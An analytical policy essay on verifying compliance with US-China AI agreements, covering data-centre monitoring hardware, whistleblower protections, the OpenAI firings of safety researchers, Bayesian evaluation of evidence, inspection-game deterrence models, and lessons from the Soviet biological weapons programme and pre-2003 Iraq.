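*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes pilots that two companies are running. Amodo is building a system that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a startup, has put monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers so that a government-funded team can try to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. This is a good arrangement because companies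 that build verification equipment have an obvious interest in reporting that it works. The paper gives no results from either pilot, and success on a few racks would not show that the equipment works across 100,000 chips owned by a hostile state.

The field is very small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people tried to agree on what to build first. They mostly settled on a basic design that combines monitoring devices engineers can add to existing data centres with a secure cluster for checking the results. They also concluded that mainland China had essentially no research community working on verification for AI treaties. This is a serious weakness because Chinese officials are unlikely to accept equipment that their own experts haven't helped to design and test.

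Governments could easily afford to fund much more research on monitoring hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Baker and colleagues identified only $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one of the main lines of hardware research, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025. Installing the hardware would cost far more, since precise monitoring might require making and fitting millions of sensors or taps, one for every chip.

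### Is Chinese compliance impossible to verify?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on technology, told Fox News in September 2026 that nobody could check whether China was honouring a commitment on AI, and contrasted this with nuclear tensions with the Soviet Union. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as the Associated Press reported in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

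Sacks is largely right about the present. The United States has no access to Chinese data centres, the strongest tools aren't ready, and the 1.16 figure shows that the simplest one can miss a great deal when used alone. Verifying a broad promise, such as a limit on all frontier training anywhere in China, would also require finding hidden clusters, which taps and meters help with least.

Nothing in the evidence suggests that the remaining problems are insoluble, and some narrow promises may become checkable much sooner than broad ones. For example, if the simulated results hold up in real facilities and China allows someone to install a fairly ordinary meter, it could show whether a declared inference site was training a model.

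The Cold War comparison also helps Sacks less than it seems. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. As War on the Rocks observes, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not the results of a technical calculation. The two countries banned the tests they could check and left the others for later, and states could do the same with AI.

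The War on the Rocks article is less hopeful about how far better technology will help. Checks that give the verifier more assurance can also expose the developer more, and limiting that exposure leaves some doubt, which opponents of an agreement can use to demand still more intrusive checks. Sacks will always be right if verification has to provide certainty. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level that a verifier might accept, and governments would have to agree on a figure like that before anyone could judge whether the tools were good enough.

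Better tools might not change the politics either. Sacks also told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused. Verification would address that fear by showing whether China had paused too. But participants in the Berkeley workshop couldn't agree on how much difference working equipment would make, since governments currently seem to think the benefits of moving fast outweigh the risks. Sacks says China has already rejected a slowdown. If that is true, the immediate obstacle is the lack of a promise to verify, which better meters or taps won't fix.

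## Insiders, interviews and intelligence

Some of a developer's staff know what it does with its chips. The other three layers that Baker and colleagues propose are whistleblower programmes, interviews of staff, and national intelligence. None of these needs new technology, so governments could start using them much sooner than taps or secure chips. It's less clear how well they would work, because a violator can pick loyal accomplices and frighten everyone else.

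### Who would know about a violation

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named in their papers on three models. OpenAI named 287 people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3 and Google 1,254 for Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who might notice a breach, such as the staff who build and maintain data centres.

The number of people who would notice depends on the violation. A secret data centre involves construction workers, guards, chip and energy suppliers, and the company's finance and legal staff. A secret training run on a declared cluster involves fewer people, mainly the engineers, the managers who ordered it and the staff who run the cluster. If a company lies about the result of a safety test, perhaps only the testers and a few executives know.

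Cheating the hardware checks would also require accomplices, some of them specialists. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only about 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, and that the few groups best at attacking chips all know each other. A verifier might be able to give most of these people a chance to report cheating.

### The chance that somebody talks

Suppose *n* people know about a violation, and each has a probability *p* of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as for random checks of data-centre records.

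| People who know | Chance of exposure in a year if *p* is 1% | If *p* is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 85 (GPT-4's core contributors) | 57% | 8% |
| 287 (all GPT-4 contributors) | 94% | 25% |
| 1,254 (all Gemini contributors) | Over 99.9% | 71% |

A violator can make a large conspiracy less likely to be exposed than the first column suggests by reducing both *n* and *p*. Dividing the work into compartments reduces *n*. If 287 people build a model but only ten know that it failed a safety test, the chance of exposure falls from 94% to 10%. Loyalty, money and fear reduce *p*.

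The formula also overstates the chance of exposure because it assumes that people decide independently, when colleagues share an employer, laws and fears. Suppose there is a 50% chance that intimidation silences everyone, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. The average chance of reporting is still 1%, but the chance of exposure with 287 people drops from 94% to 50%.

Nobody knows the value of *p* at any AI company. Baker and colleagues expect that *n* could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering, though executives and data-centre workers would probably remain.

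### How a verifier could hear from staff

Employees can't report a false declaration if they have never seen it. Baker and colleagues suggest letting them read their employer's declarations about their own work, on a computer that the company and the verifier guard together. An engineer who spent July on a training run would notice if the run was missing from that month's declaration.

Encrypted messages offer little protection to someone whose computer is bugged or whose desk is on camera. The company would therefore regularly send relevant staff to a building that the verifier has secured. Everyone would stay for the same length of time so a whistleblower wouldn't stand out. The company might send impostors, but the verifier could check their publications and ask them about the job. The impostors might also confess.

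Employees also need a reason to take the risk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines that their tips help produce, and says it awarded about $600 million in 2023. An international scheme could also offer asylum. But rewards tempt people to invent violations, so Baker and colleagues would pay only after independent confirmation. An inspector can check a report of a secret data centre by visiting the address, but a claim that managers ignored a test result may be impossible to confirm without the company's records.

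Interviews can reveal a violation even if nobody intends to report one. The verifier could ask ten engineers separately what they worked on, then compare the answers with each other and with the declaration. Limiting the questions to an agreed list protects trade secrets but also helps the company rehearse its staff. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, since governments could abuse them.

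Intelligence agencies can recruit sources, intercept messages or break into computers without the other side's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. But outsiders usually can't check what these agencies find. In October 2026 The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, the company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, was a Chinese intelligence asset (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A foreign government can't assess that conclusion without seeing the intelligence behind it. Agencies can also be fooled by a planted defector or a source who lies for personal gain, as happened before the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

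### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but didn't provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its weapons programme through a huge new organisation, Biopreparat. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that Biopreparat used civilian research as its cover story.

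In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. A military biological facility stood just upwind of the affected neighbourhood. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, which was plausible because livestock can catch anthrax naturally. In 1980 American intelligence analysts argued that the military was responsible. Some American allies and independent experts replied that the evidence was thin, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

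The sceptics had good reason for doubt at the time. The location was suspicious, but it didn't rule out bad meat as the cause. Even proof of a leak wouldn't have settled whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty, because the treaty allows work on dangerous germs for protective purposes, such as developing vaccines. The accusation also came from a rival government, and nobody had a right to inspect the site.

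Evidence that could have settled the cause of the outbreak already existed in Sverdlovsk, but the investigations that used it had to wait until outsiders could get into the city. Eating infected meat causes intestinal anthrax, while breathing in spores causes a different form of the disease. Local pathologists had saved autopsy samples, and Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that international experts examined them and showed that infected meat was not the cause. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reports that Russian and American researchers also spent two years interviewing survivors and studying health records, and traced the outbreak to the military laboratory.

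Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. He could describe the weapons programme itself, which the outbreak alone could not reveal. The governments got this evidence before the public did. A British newspaper first identified Pasechnik in 1994, according to Raymond Zilinskas, a specialist in biological weapons. Independent experts therefore argued for years without the best witness's evidence.

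Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief from 1988, left for the United States in 1992. He confirmed that the programme had been massive and still existed, according to the encyclopedia article *Soviet biological weapons program*. His account, coming from a second senior insider, made it much less likely that Pasechnik had invented or exaggerated the story. In a 1999 book Alibek blamed the Sverdlovsk leak on a missing air filter, but Dawn makes clear that he was only repeating what others had said.

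The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that military researchers trying to make a germ weapon had caused the outbreak. Yeltsin had been Sverdlovsk's Communist Party chief in 1979, and the admission embarrassed the Russian state, so it was strong evidence. It showed that the American analysts had been right on the main question, but some Western suspicions were wrong. The suspicion that Soviet scientists had made the anthrax deadlier than normal took 37 years to disprove, according to Scientific American.

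The case is also a reason to be careful with the formula, because it shows that having thousands of staff does not guarantee a leak. Biopreparat employed about 50,000 people at 52 sites, according to The National Interest's *In 1979, the Soviet Union Covered Up a Bio 'Chernobyl'*. If it had been that large for the 15 years before Pasechnik defected, one senior defector would imply a *p* of about one in 750,000 per year. At that rate, an AI project with 1,254 staff would have a 0.2% chance of exposure in a year. This estimate is very rough, since many employees probably never knew what their work was for, and the rate among those who did must have been higher. AI researchers can also travel and change jobs far more easily than Soviet weapons scientists could.

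### Legal protection in the United States, Europe and China

American law protects AI whistleblowers only in some cases. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees. Most protections for private-sector workers cover only specific kinds of wrongdoing, and many of the most serious AI risks aren't illegal.

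California's SB 53 fills part of the gap. It protects covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, defined as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a company has violated SB 53 itself. The second protection could matter more for checking promises, because the law requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. An employee who reports that a company ignored its own thresholds may therefore be protected even if there is no immediate danger of catastrophe. According to the Future of Life Institute, companies must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and Illinois's SB 315 has similar provisions.

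A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, whether or not anyone has broken a law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026. It was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

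The European Union offers broader protection. Its 2019 Whistleblowing Directive protects workers who report breaches of many EU laws, and the AI Act extends this to breaches of the Act. The directive also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger. But most staff at frontier developers work outside the EU.

In 2019, China's State Council told regulators to reward and protect insiders who report serious violations. These reports go to Chinese authorities, who could use them to enforce China's own rules, but a foreign government might never learn of them.

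### What companies promise their staff

The Future of Life Institute graded whistleblowing policies in its Summer 2026 index, scoring 29 items from 0 to 10 and giving a zero where it found no information. One item especially relevant to outside verification is whether the policy protects staff who report AI risks to regulators and dedicated outside safety bodies.

| Company | Overall policy quality | Protection for reports to outside safety bodies | Full policy public |
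|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 10 | Yes |
| Google | 5.6 | 10 | No |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 0 | Yes |
| Meta | 4.7 | 0 | No |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | No |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | No |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0 | 0 | No |

The four leading companies got full marks for protecting staff who report violations of safety frameworks. None of the nine companies assessed got any points for monitoring whether a whistleblower suffers retaliation after the investigation ends.

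A good policy doesn't guarantee that a company will treat employees who speak out well. Alibaba's code of ethics forbids retaliation, yet in 2021 the company dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director, who faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Companies can also use money to silence people before they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Sayidali and colleagues note that OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

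### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had pushed for developers to preserve models' written reasoning, which helps people spot misbehaviour. Korbak was also OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face hack.

The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by the Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September a news site reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety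 researcher whom METR had contracted to help with the Hugging Face inquiry. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three.

Korbak says managers gave only one reason for the firing, how Korbak had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (The Indian Express, 2026). Balesni says OpenAI complained of too much contact with outside safety organisations and implied a leak of company secrets. Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal on monitoring, but says OpenAI had authorised the contact and the proposal contained no secrets. Wang says the stated reason was access to an executive's email, which OpenAI had granted for recruiting and which Wang had asked the company to remove. All three deny leaking confidential information, and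 Greenblatt denies being the news site's source.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said its investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

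Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI hasn't said what information the researchers allegedly mishandled. A company with a real leak may have good legal reasons for saying little. But as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* argues, a company that had retaliated would also have strong incentives not to admit it, so the denial does little to reassure the remaining staff.

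Whoever is right, employees who don't know what contact with an auditor is allowed will tend to avoid it, and that damages verification. Wang warned that staff would be too afraid to tell auditors what was happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. The letter asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, called those rules a key early test. OpenAI says it agrees with the letter's recommendations and will embed outside assessors.

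Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" and says its employees should share information with them. The company excludes a few subjects that it considers likely to leak, including model architectures. But changing a model's architecture can make its reasoning harder to monitor, which is what the three OpenAI researchers were worried about.

### Could an employee safely tell a foreign or neutral body?

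An American employee who found that a company had broken its safety framework could report it to Californian authorities with some protection under the state's SB 53. Reporting it to METR would be riskier, because METR is a nonprofit and the law protects reports to the authorities. Telling the Chinese government could be a crime under the US Economic Espionage Act, which punishes people who steal trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

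A Chinese employee who contacted American officials would probably be in greater danger. China's counter-espionage law covers documents and data related to national security, and the authorities could decide that these include a frontier model's test results. The employee's company would probably not help, given the scores of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu.

No neutral body currently has permission from both the US and Chinese governments to receive reports from insiders. The Paris Call's whistleblower channels won't help, because neither government signed the call. The planned US-China incident channel would connect officials, not employees.

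Reporting would be safe only if both governments authorised it in law and agreed on what an employee may disclose. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting reports to a description of the violation and enough information to investigate it, with no transfer of models, data or code. A verification office could hire interviewers from third countries, and companies could ask their staff afterwards whether the interviewers had pressed for secrets. The United States would have to accept the same arrangement at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that may be as hard to negotiate as access to Chinese companies.

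For now, a foreign government is most likely to hear from people who have already left, as Pasechnik had, or from sources its spies have recruited. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of whistleblowing at DeepSeek or Zhipu. Their staff have no safe way to report a breach abroad, so the lack of a record is almost no evidence that the companies are keeping their promises.

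## How to weigh incomplete evidence

The strength of a piece of evidence, such as a lack of whistleblowers or a failed safety test, depends on how likely it would be if the developer were complying, compared with how likely it would be if the developer weren't.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, turns this comparison into arithmetic. Let C mean that a claim about the developer is true, and let E be a new piece of evidence. Then

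P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)]

P(C) is the verifier's confidence in the claim before seeing the evidence, and P(C | E) is their confidence after seeing it. P(E | C) is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, and P(E | not C) is its probability if the claim is false.

In an invented example, a verifier starts out 70% confident that a developer tested its latest model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. The developer then publishes no safety report. The verifier estimates a 60% chance that a developer that had run the tests would publish no report, perhaps because it sends its results only to regulators, and a 95% chance that a developer that had skipped them would publish none.

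In 1,000 such cases, the developer would run the tests in 700 and stay silent in 420 of those. It would skip the tests in the other 300 and stay silent in 285 of those. Of the 705 silent developers, 420 would have run the tests, so silence lowers the verifier's confidence that a developer ran them from 70% to about 60%. The drop may need to be smaller for a Chinese developer, since silence is normal in China, where SemiAnalysis could match safety results to only 31 of 857 releases. If a Chinese developer that ran the tests had a 90% chance of staying silent, confidence would fall only to 69%.

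Suppose the verifier instead obtains an authentic internal message in which a manager cancels the tests to meet the launch date. A developer that ran the tests would rarely produce such a message, though it might if somebody later overruled the manager, so say the probability is 0.01. Most developers that skipped the tests wouldn't leave such a message to be found either, so say the probability for them is 0.2. In 1,000 cases, the verifier would see the message from 7 developers that ran the tests and 60 that didn't. Confidence that the developer ran the tests falls to about 10%. The message is strong evidence even though most violators wouldn't produce it, because a violator is 20 times as likely to produce it as a developer that ran the tests.

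A verifier can also add up evidence that points in different directions, by applying the rule once for each piece.

| Evidence (invented) | Probability if the developer ran the tests | Probability if it didn't | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 70% |
| No safety report | 0.6 | 0.95 | 60% |
| Outsiders find that the model helps with attacks | 0.3 | 0.6 | 42% |
| A former employee describes the tests in detail | 0.3 | 0.05 | 82% |

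This only works if the pieces of evidence are independent. If three newspapers each report that the developer has published nothing, a verifier who counts the reports as three separate pieces of evidence will end up at 37% instead of 60%, despite having learned only one fact. Partial dependence is harder to spot. CAISI and AISI got similar results for GLM-5.2, but their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement between two entirely separate tests would have been, because CAISI had used AISI's software.

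Bayes' rule also implies that if silence counts against a developer, publication must count in its favour, so a verifier who would become more suspicious either way is not using the evidence. In the first example, a developer that ran the tests publishes with probability 0.4 and one that skipped them with probability 0.05, so a published report would raise the verifier's confidence that the tests were run from 70% to 95%.

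### Choosing the starting figure

The 70% starting estimate needs a basis. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the mathematics of verification, observes that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, which suggests starting high. But those parties mostly operate under treaties with established inspections, and Downs and colleagues would add that many of those treaties required little. A lower figure seems more sensible for a promise that could make a developer lose its place in the AI race.

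Two officials who start from different figures may still disagree after seeing the same evidence. If one starts at 50% and the other at 90%, the missing report takes them to 39% and 85%, which leaves them no closer. The manager's message would take them to 5% and 31%, so both would think the developer had probably skipped the tests. A verdict should therefore give the starting figure and the probabilities behind it, with a range that covers reasonable alternatives. If that range runs from 39% to 85%, mostly because the starting figures differ, policymakers need to know that, even though the finding is unimpressive.

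Each claim needs its own probability estimate, since a developer might be 95% likely to have published its thresholds but only 40% likely to have tested its models against them.

### False alarms

A verifier that makes enough checks will eventually accuse a developer that has done nothing wrong. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) describes two errors an inspector can make, which are raising an alarm about a party that behaved legally (a false alarm) and raising none about a party that didn't (a missed detection). An inspector can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

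Suppose a verifier checks 20 data centres once a month, which makes 240 checks a year. Each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the rate researchers chose for the power-meter test described earlier. If every site is complying, the verifier should expect 240 × 0.01 = 2.4 false alarms a year. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99^240, or 91%.

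Most alarms may then be false even when somebody is cheating. If one of the 240 checks covers a real violation, and the test has a 90% chance of catching it, the verifier can expect 0.9 true alarms a year and about 2.4 false ones, so only about 27% of alarms are real. An official who has heard that the test has a 1% error rate could easily assume that an alarm is 99% likely to be real.

Confirming each alarm with a second, independent test of the same quality would cut false alarms to about one every 40 years. It would also reduce the chance of catching a real violation from 90% to 81%, which is usually a good trade-off. But the second test has to work differently from the first. If a harmless batch job draws power in the same pattern as training, a second power meter will raise the same false alarm.

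Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over governments monitoring foreign AI developers because they can investigate and resolve false alarms. *Unannounced Interim Inspections* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2011) models surprise visits to nuclear facilities in which a false alarm leaves both sides worse off. Once inspectors resolve the alarm, however, they know that nothing illegal had happened. A visit without an alarm can't establish this if the test sometimes misses violations. The paper concludes that inspectors can ignore false alarms when planning the timing of their visits. That conclusion relies on alarms being resolved, and the model also includes a stocktaking at the end of the period that finds any violation with certainty. AI has no such stocktaking, and a foreign government with no access to a data centre can't resolve an alarm, so an innocent developer could remain under suspicion indefinitely.

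### Inspection games

The arithmetic so far treats the developer's behaviour as fixed, but a developer that wants to cheat will study the inspections and choose when to do it. Inspection games, which date from the arms control talks of the early 1960s, are mathematical models of this contest. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) studies an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events, such as tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), which extends Dresher's work, explains that the inspected party can count the inspections already used.

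In the simplest case, an inspector can make one visit in two months. Suppose a developer gains 1 from an undetected breach and loses 1 if caught. If the inspector always visits in the same month, the developer cheats in the other. The inspector does best by choosing at random, visiting in January with probability 1/3 and otherwise saving the visit for February.

A developer that cheats in January then has a 2/3 chance of gaining 1 and a 1/3 chance of losing 1, for an average gain of 1/3. A developer that waits has a 1/3 chance of seeing the inspector use up the visit that month. It can then cheat safely, so its average gain is also 1/3. The developer can't raise its average gain by choosing when to cheat. But it still gains from cheating, so one visit in two months is too few to deter it.

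Dresher assumed that whatever one side loses, the other gains. In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game* (1966), Michael Maschler dropped this assumption because a caught violation is bad for both sides, since the inspector's main aim was to prevent it. He also let the inspector announce the odds of inspection in advance. The other side has already promised to comply, so it can't reply with an open threat to break its word. In von Stengel's version of this game, a believable announcement is enough to make the inspected party comply for as long as any inspections remain. An AI verifier could likewise publish how often it will inspect while keeping the dates secret.

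Diplomats have complained that inspection-game models insult states by assuming they might cheat on agreements they have ratified. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, replied that nobody can show compliance is in a state's interest without working out what the state would get by cheating.

### How likely detection has to be

Avenhaus also derives a simple condition for deterrence. Let *G* be what a developer gains from an undetected breach, *L* what it loses if the verifier catches it, and *p* the chance of detection. If compliance brings neither gain nor loss, cheating is worth on average

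(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

The developer has no reason to cheat if this is zero or less. Rearranging gives

*p* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $200 million by skipping its safety tests and launching early if it isn't caught, and would lose $600 million in fines and cancelled contracts if it is. The chance of detection has to be at least 200/(200 + 600), or 25%, to remove the financial incentive to skip the tests.

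| Gain compared with loss | Minimum chance of detection |
|---|---|
| One third as large | 25% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 9 times as large | 90% |
| 99 times as large | 99% |

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might accept 90% confidence of catching a violation. That would deter a developer only if the gain from cheating undetected was no more than nine times the loss from being caught.

Avenhaus applied a similar calculation to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where the chance of meeting an inspector has to equal the fare divided by the fine. The real figures roughly fitted, but the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, when under the model they should have broken even. One reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognised them. A developer that can tell when a check is coming has the same advantage, so *p* has to be the chance of catching a developer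 that is trying to avoid detection, which may be much lower than the chance of catching a careless one.

False alarms raise the required chance of detection because they make compliance less attractive. If a complying developer has a chance *α* of a false alarm that costs it *F*, the condition becomes *p* ≥ (*G* + *αF*) / (*G* + *L*). Suppose a false accusation would cost the developer above $100 million, and it has a 91% chance of facing one each year. The minimum chance of detection over the year then rises from 25% to 36%. The verifier can't avoid this problem by eliminating false alarms, because in Avenhaus's model an inspector who never risks a false alarm never detects anything.

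The size of *L* depends on what governments do after they detect a breach, and technical proposals often leave that out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, acknowledges that its analysis ends at detection and doesn't specify what response would deter a violator. If nobody responds, *L* is zero and the condition requires detection to be certain.

### When the prize is a decisive lead

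The condition is reassuring for ordinary commercial cheating, but it breaks down if a developer or its government expects the breach to produce a decisive lead, meaning an AI advantage so great that rivals could no longer catch up or resist. One problem is that *G* could be very large. If the gain is 1,000 times the loss, the chance of detection has to be 99.9%, and no method described so far comes close to that.

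The condition also assumes that a developer loses its gain when the verifier catches it, as it would if inspectors stopped a training run halfway. If they find out only after the developer has finished the model and put it to use, the developer keeps the gain. Cheating is then worth *G* − *p* × *L*, and deterring it requires *p* ≥ *G*/*L*. If the gain is larger than the loss, even certain detection won't deter the developer. *L* may also shrink, because a state with a decisive lead might be able to ignore sanctions.

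Timing therefore matters as much as the chance of detection. *Timely inspection and deterrence* analyses inspections with a "critical time", the longest interval in which the inspector can discover a violation and still achieve the purpose of the agreement. For AI, the critical time has to leave room for governments to respond. Von Stengel gives the example of a state that steals nuclear material a little at a time, for which the most valuable theft may be the one that completes a bomb. A secret training run may also produce most of its value near the end, so early detection could remove most of the gain.

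The gain that matters is the one the developer expects, which may be wildly wrong. A government that believes AI will give it a decisive lead could cheat despite a risk of getting caught that would deter a more sceptical one. The verifier has to estimate those beliefs from outside.

### Iraq before 2003

American intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake about Iraq. In October 2002 they judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them, and probably had up to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons. After the US-led invasion in March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no revived nuclear programme, no biological weapons stockpile or mobile plants, and no substantial chemical stockpile. The Arms Control Association reported that a commission appointed by President George W. Bush told him the agencies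 had been "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgements.

US intelligence agencies had good reasons to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden much of its nuclear programme. In November 1990 they thought Iraq probably wouldn't have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer to having one, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the WMD Commission's report. They were determined not to underestimate Iraq again.

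Iraqi leaders secretly destroyed much of what they hadn't declared, along with the evidence, when United Nations inspections proved more intrusive than they had expected. *Misreading Intentions*, the CIA's 2006 review of its own errors, describes this destruction (National Security Archive, 2012). Iraq's declarations were therefore incomplete, and it could no longer prove that the missing weapons were gone.

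In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq feared what he would reveal and began to disclose more. It admitted that it had hidden Scud-type missiles and said it had destroyed them by late 1991. Inspectors couldn't verify this and became more suspicious, according to *Regime Strategic Intent*, part of the Iraq Survey Group's report. Analysts at the time took Iraq's moves towards openness as further proof that it was good at hiding things. The CIA later concluded that the moves had been genuine, though clumsy.

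Saddam also had a reason not to look disarmed. He believed that chemical weapons had stopped Iranian offensives in the 1980–88 war, and he still regarded Iran as the main enemy. RFE/RL reported that the survey group found he had deliberately left it unclear whether Iraq had such weapons, mainly to deter Iran. Many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002, so a spy among them could have sincerely reported weapons that didn't exist.

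The agencies made things worse by mishandling the evidence. Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, and most agencies believed they were for enriching uranium. The tubes exactly matched the dimensions and material of those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called it a cover story. This violated Bayes' rule, because it meant that no evidence could count against their theory.

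The agencies also counted a single source many times. Almost everything they knew about the mobile biological plants came from one informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made it up. The commission found that frequent briefings to the president on the same topic made claims seem confirmed even when the briefings all drew on the same source. Doubts about Curveball had become serious before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case to the United Nations, but nobody told him.

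The commission objected that the analysts' suspicion that Iraq still had weapons "hardened into a presumption", so that Iraq had to prove its innocence, and that the agencies didn't tell policymakers how little evidence they had. It didn't blame the analysts for the suspicion itself. Iraq's records were likely to have gaps whether it was hiding weapons or had destroyed them in secret, so the gaps should have changed the agencies' confidence only slightly, as the missing safety report did in the invented example.

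A claim-by-claim verdict would have been much closer to the truth. Iraq had met the most important part of its obligations, because it had essentially lost its banned weapons capability in 1991. But it had failed to declare everything it was required to, and, as the agencies correctly judged, it had deployed missiles that exceeded the permitted range. The survey group also concluded that Saddam wanted to preserve Iraq's expertise and rebuild the weapons once sanctions ended, although it found no written plan for doing so.

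### Misjudging a rival

The CIA's review blamed analysts for failing to look at events "through an Iraqi prism". They assumed that a leader with no weapons would do everything possible to prove it, because an American official threatened with invasion would have done so. The Vindicator's *The CIA misread Saddam* reports that Saddam also misread American intentions, partly because he thought the CIA was much better at spying than it was. Presumably he expected it to know that he had little left to hide.

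An American judging a Chinese AI company could easily repeat this error. A leading American developer with good safety results would probably publish them to reassure customers and legislators, so silence looks to an American like a sign of a violation. A Chinese company whose main audience is its regulator has less reason to publish. The verifier needs someone who knows the company's situation to estimate how often a complying developer there would stay silent. Without that estimate, the 0.6 in the example is just a guess about what an American company would do.

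Reading all conduct as hostile is hard to correct, because a proven deceiver deserves some extra suspicion. Iraq had repeatedly cheated and backed down when caught, and ignoring that would have been foolish. But past deception should lower a verifier's initial estimate of compliance once, without also changing how the verifier interprets all later evidence. When Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, a hostile observer could have called the delay a publicity stunt, but would have called an immediate release reckless. A verifier can guard against this by writing down, before the developer acts, which actions would raise its confidence and by how much.

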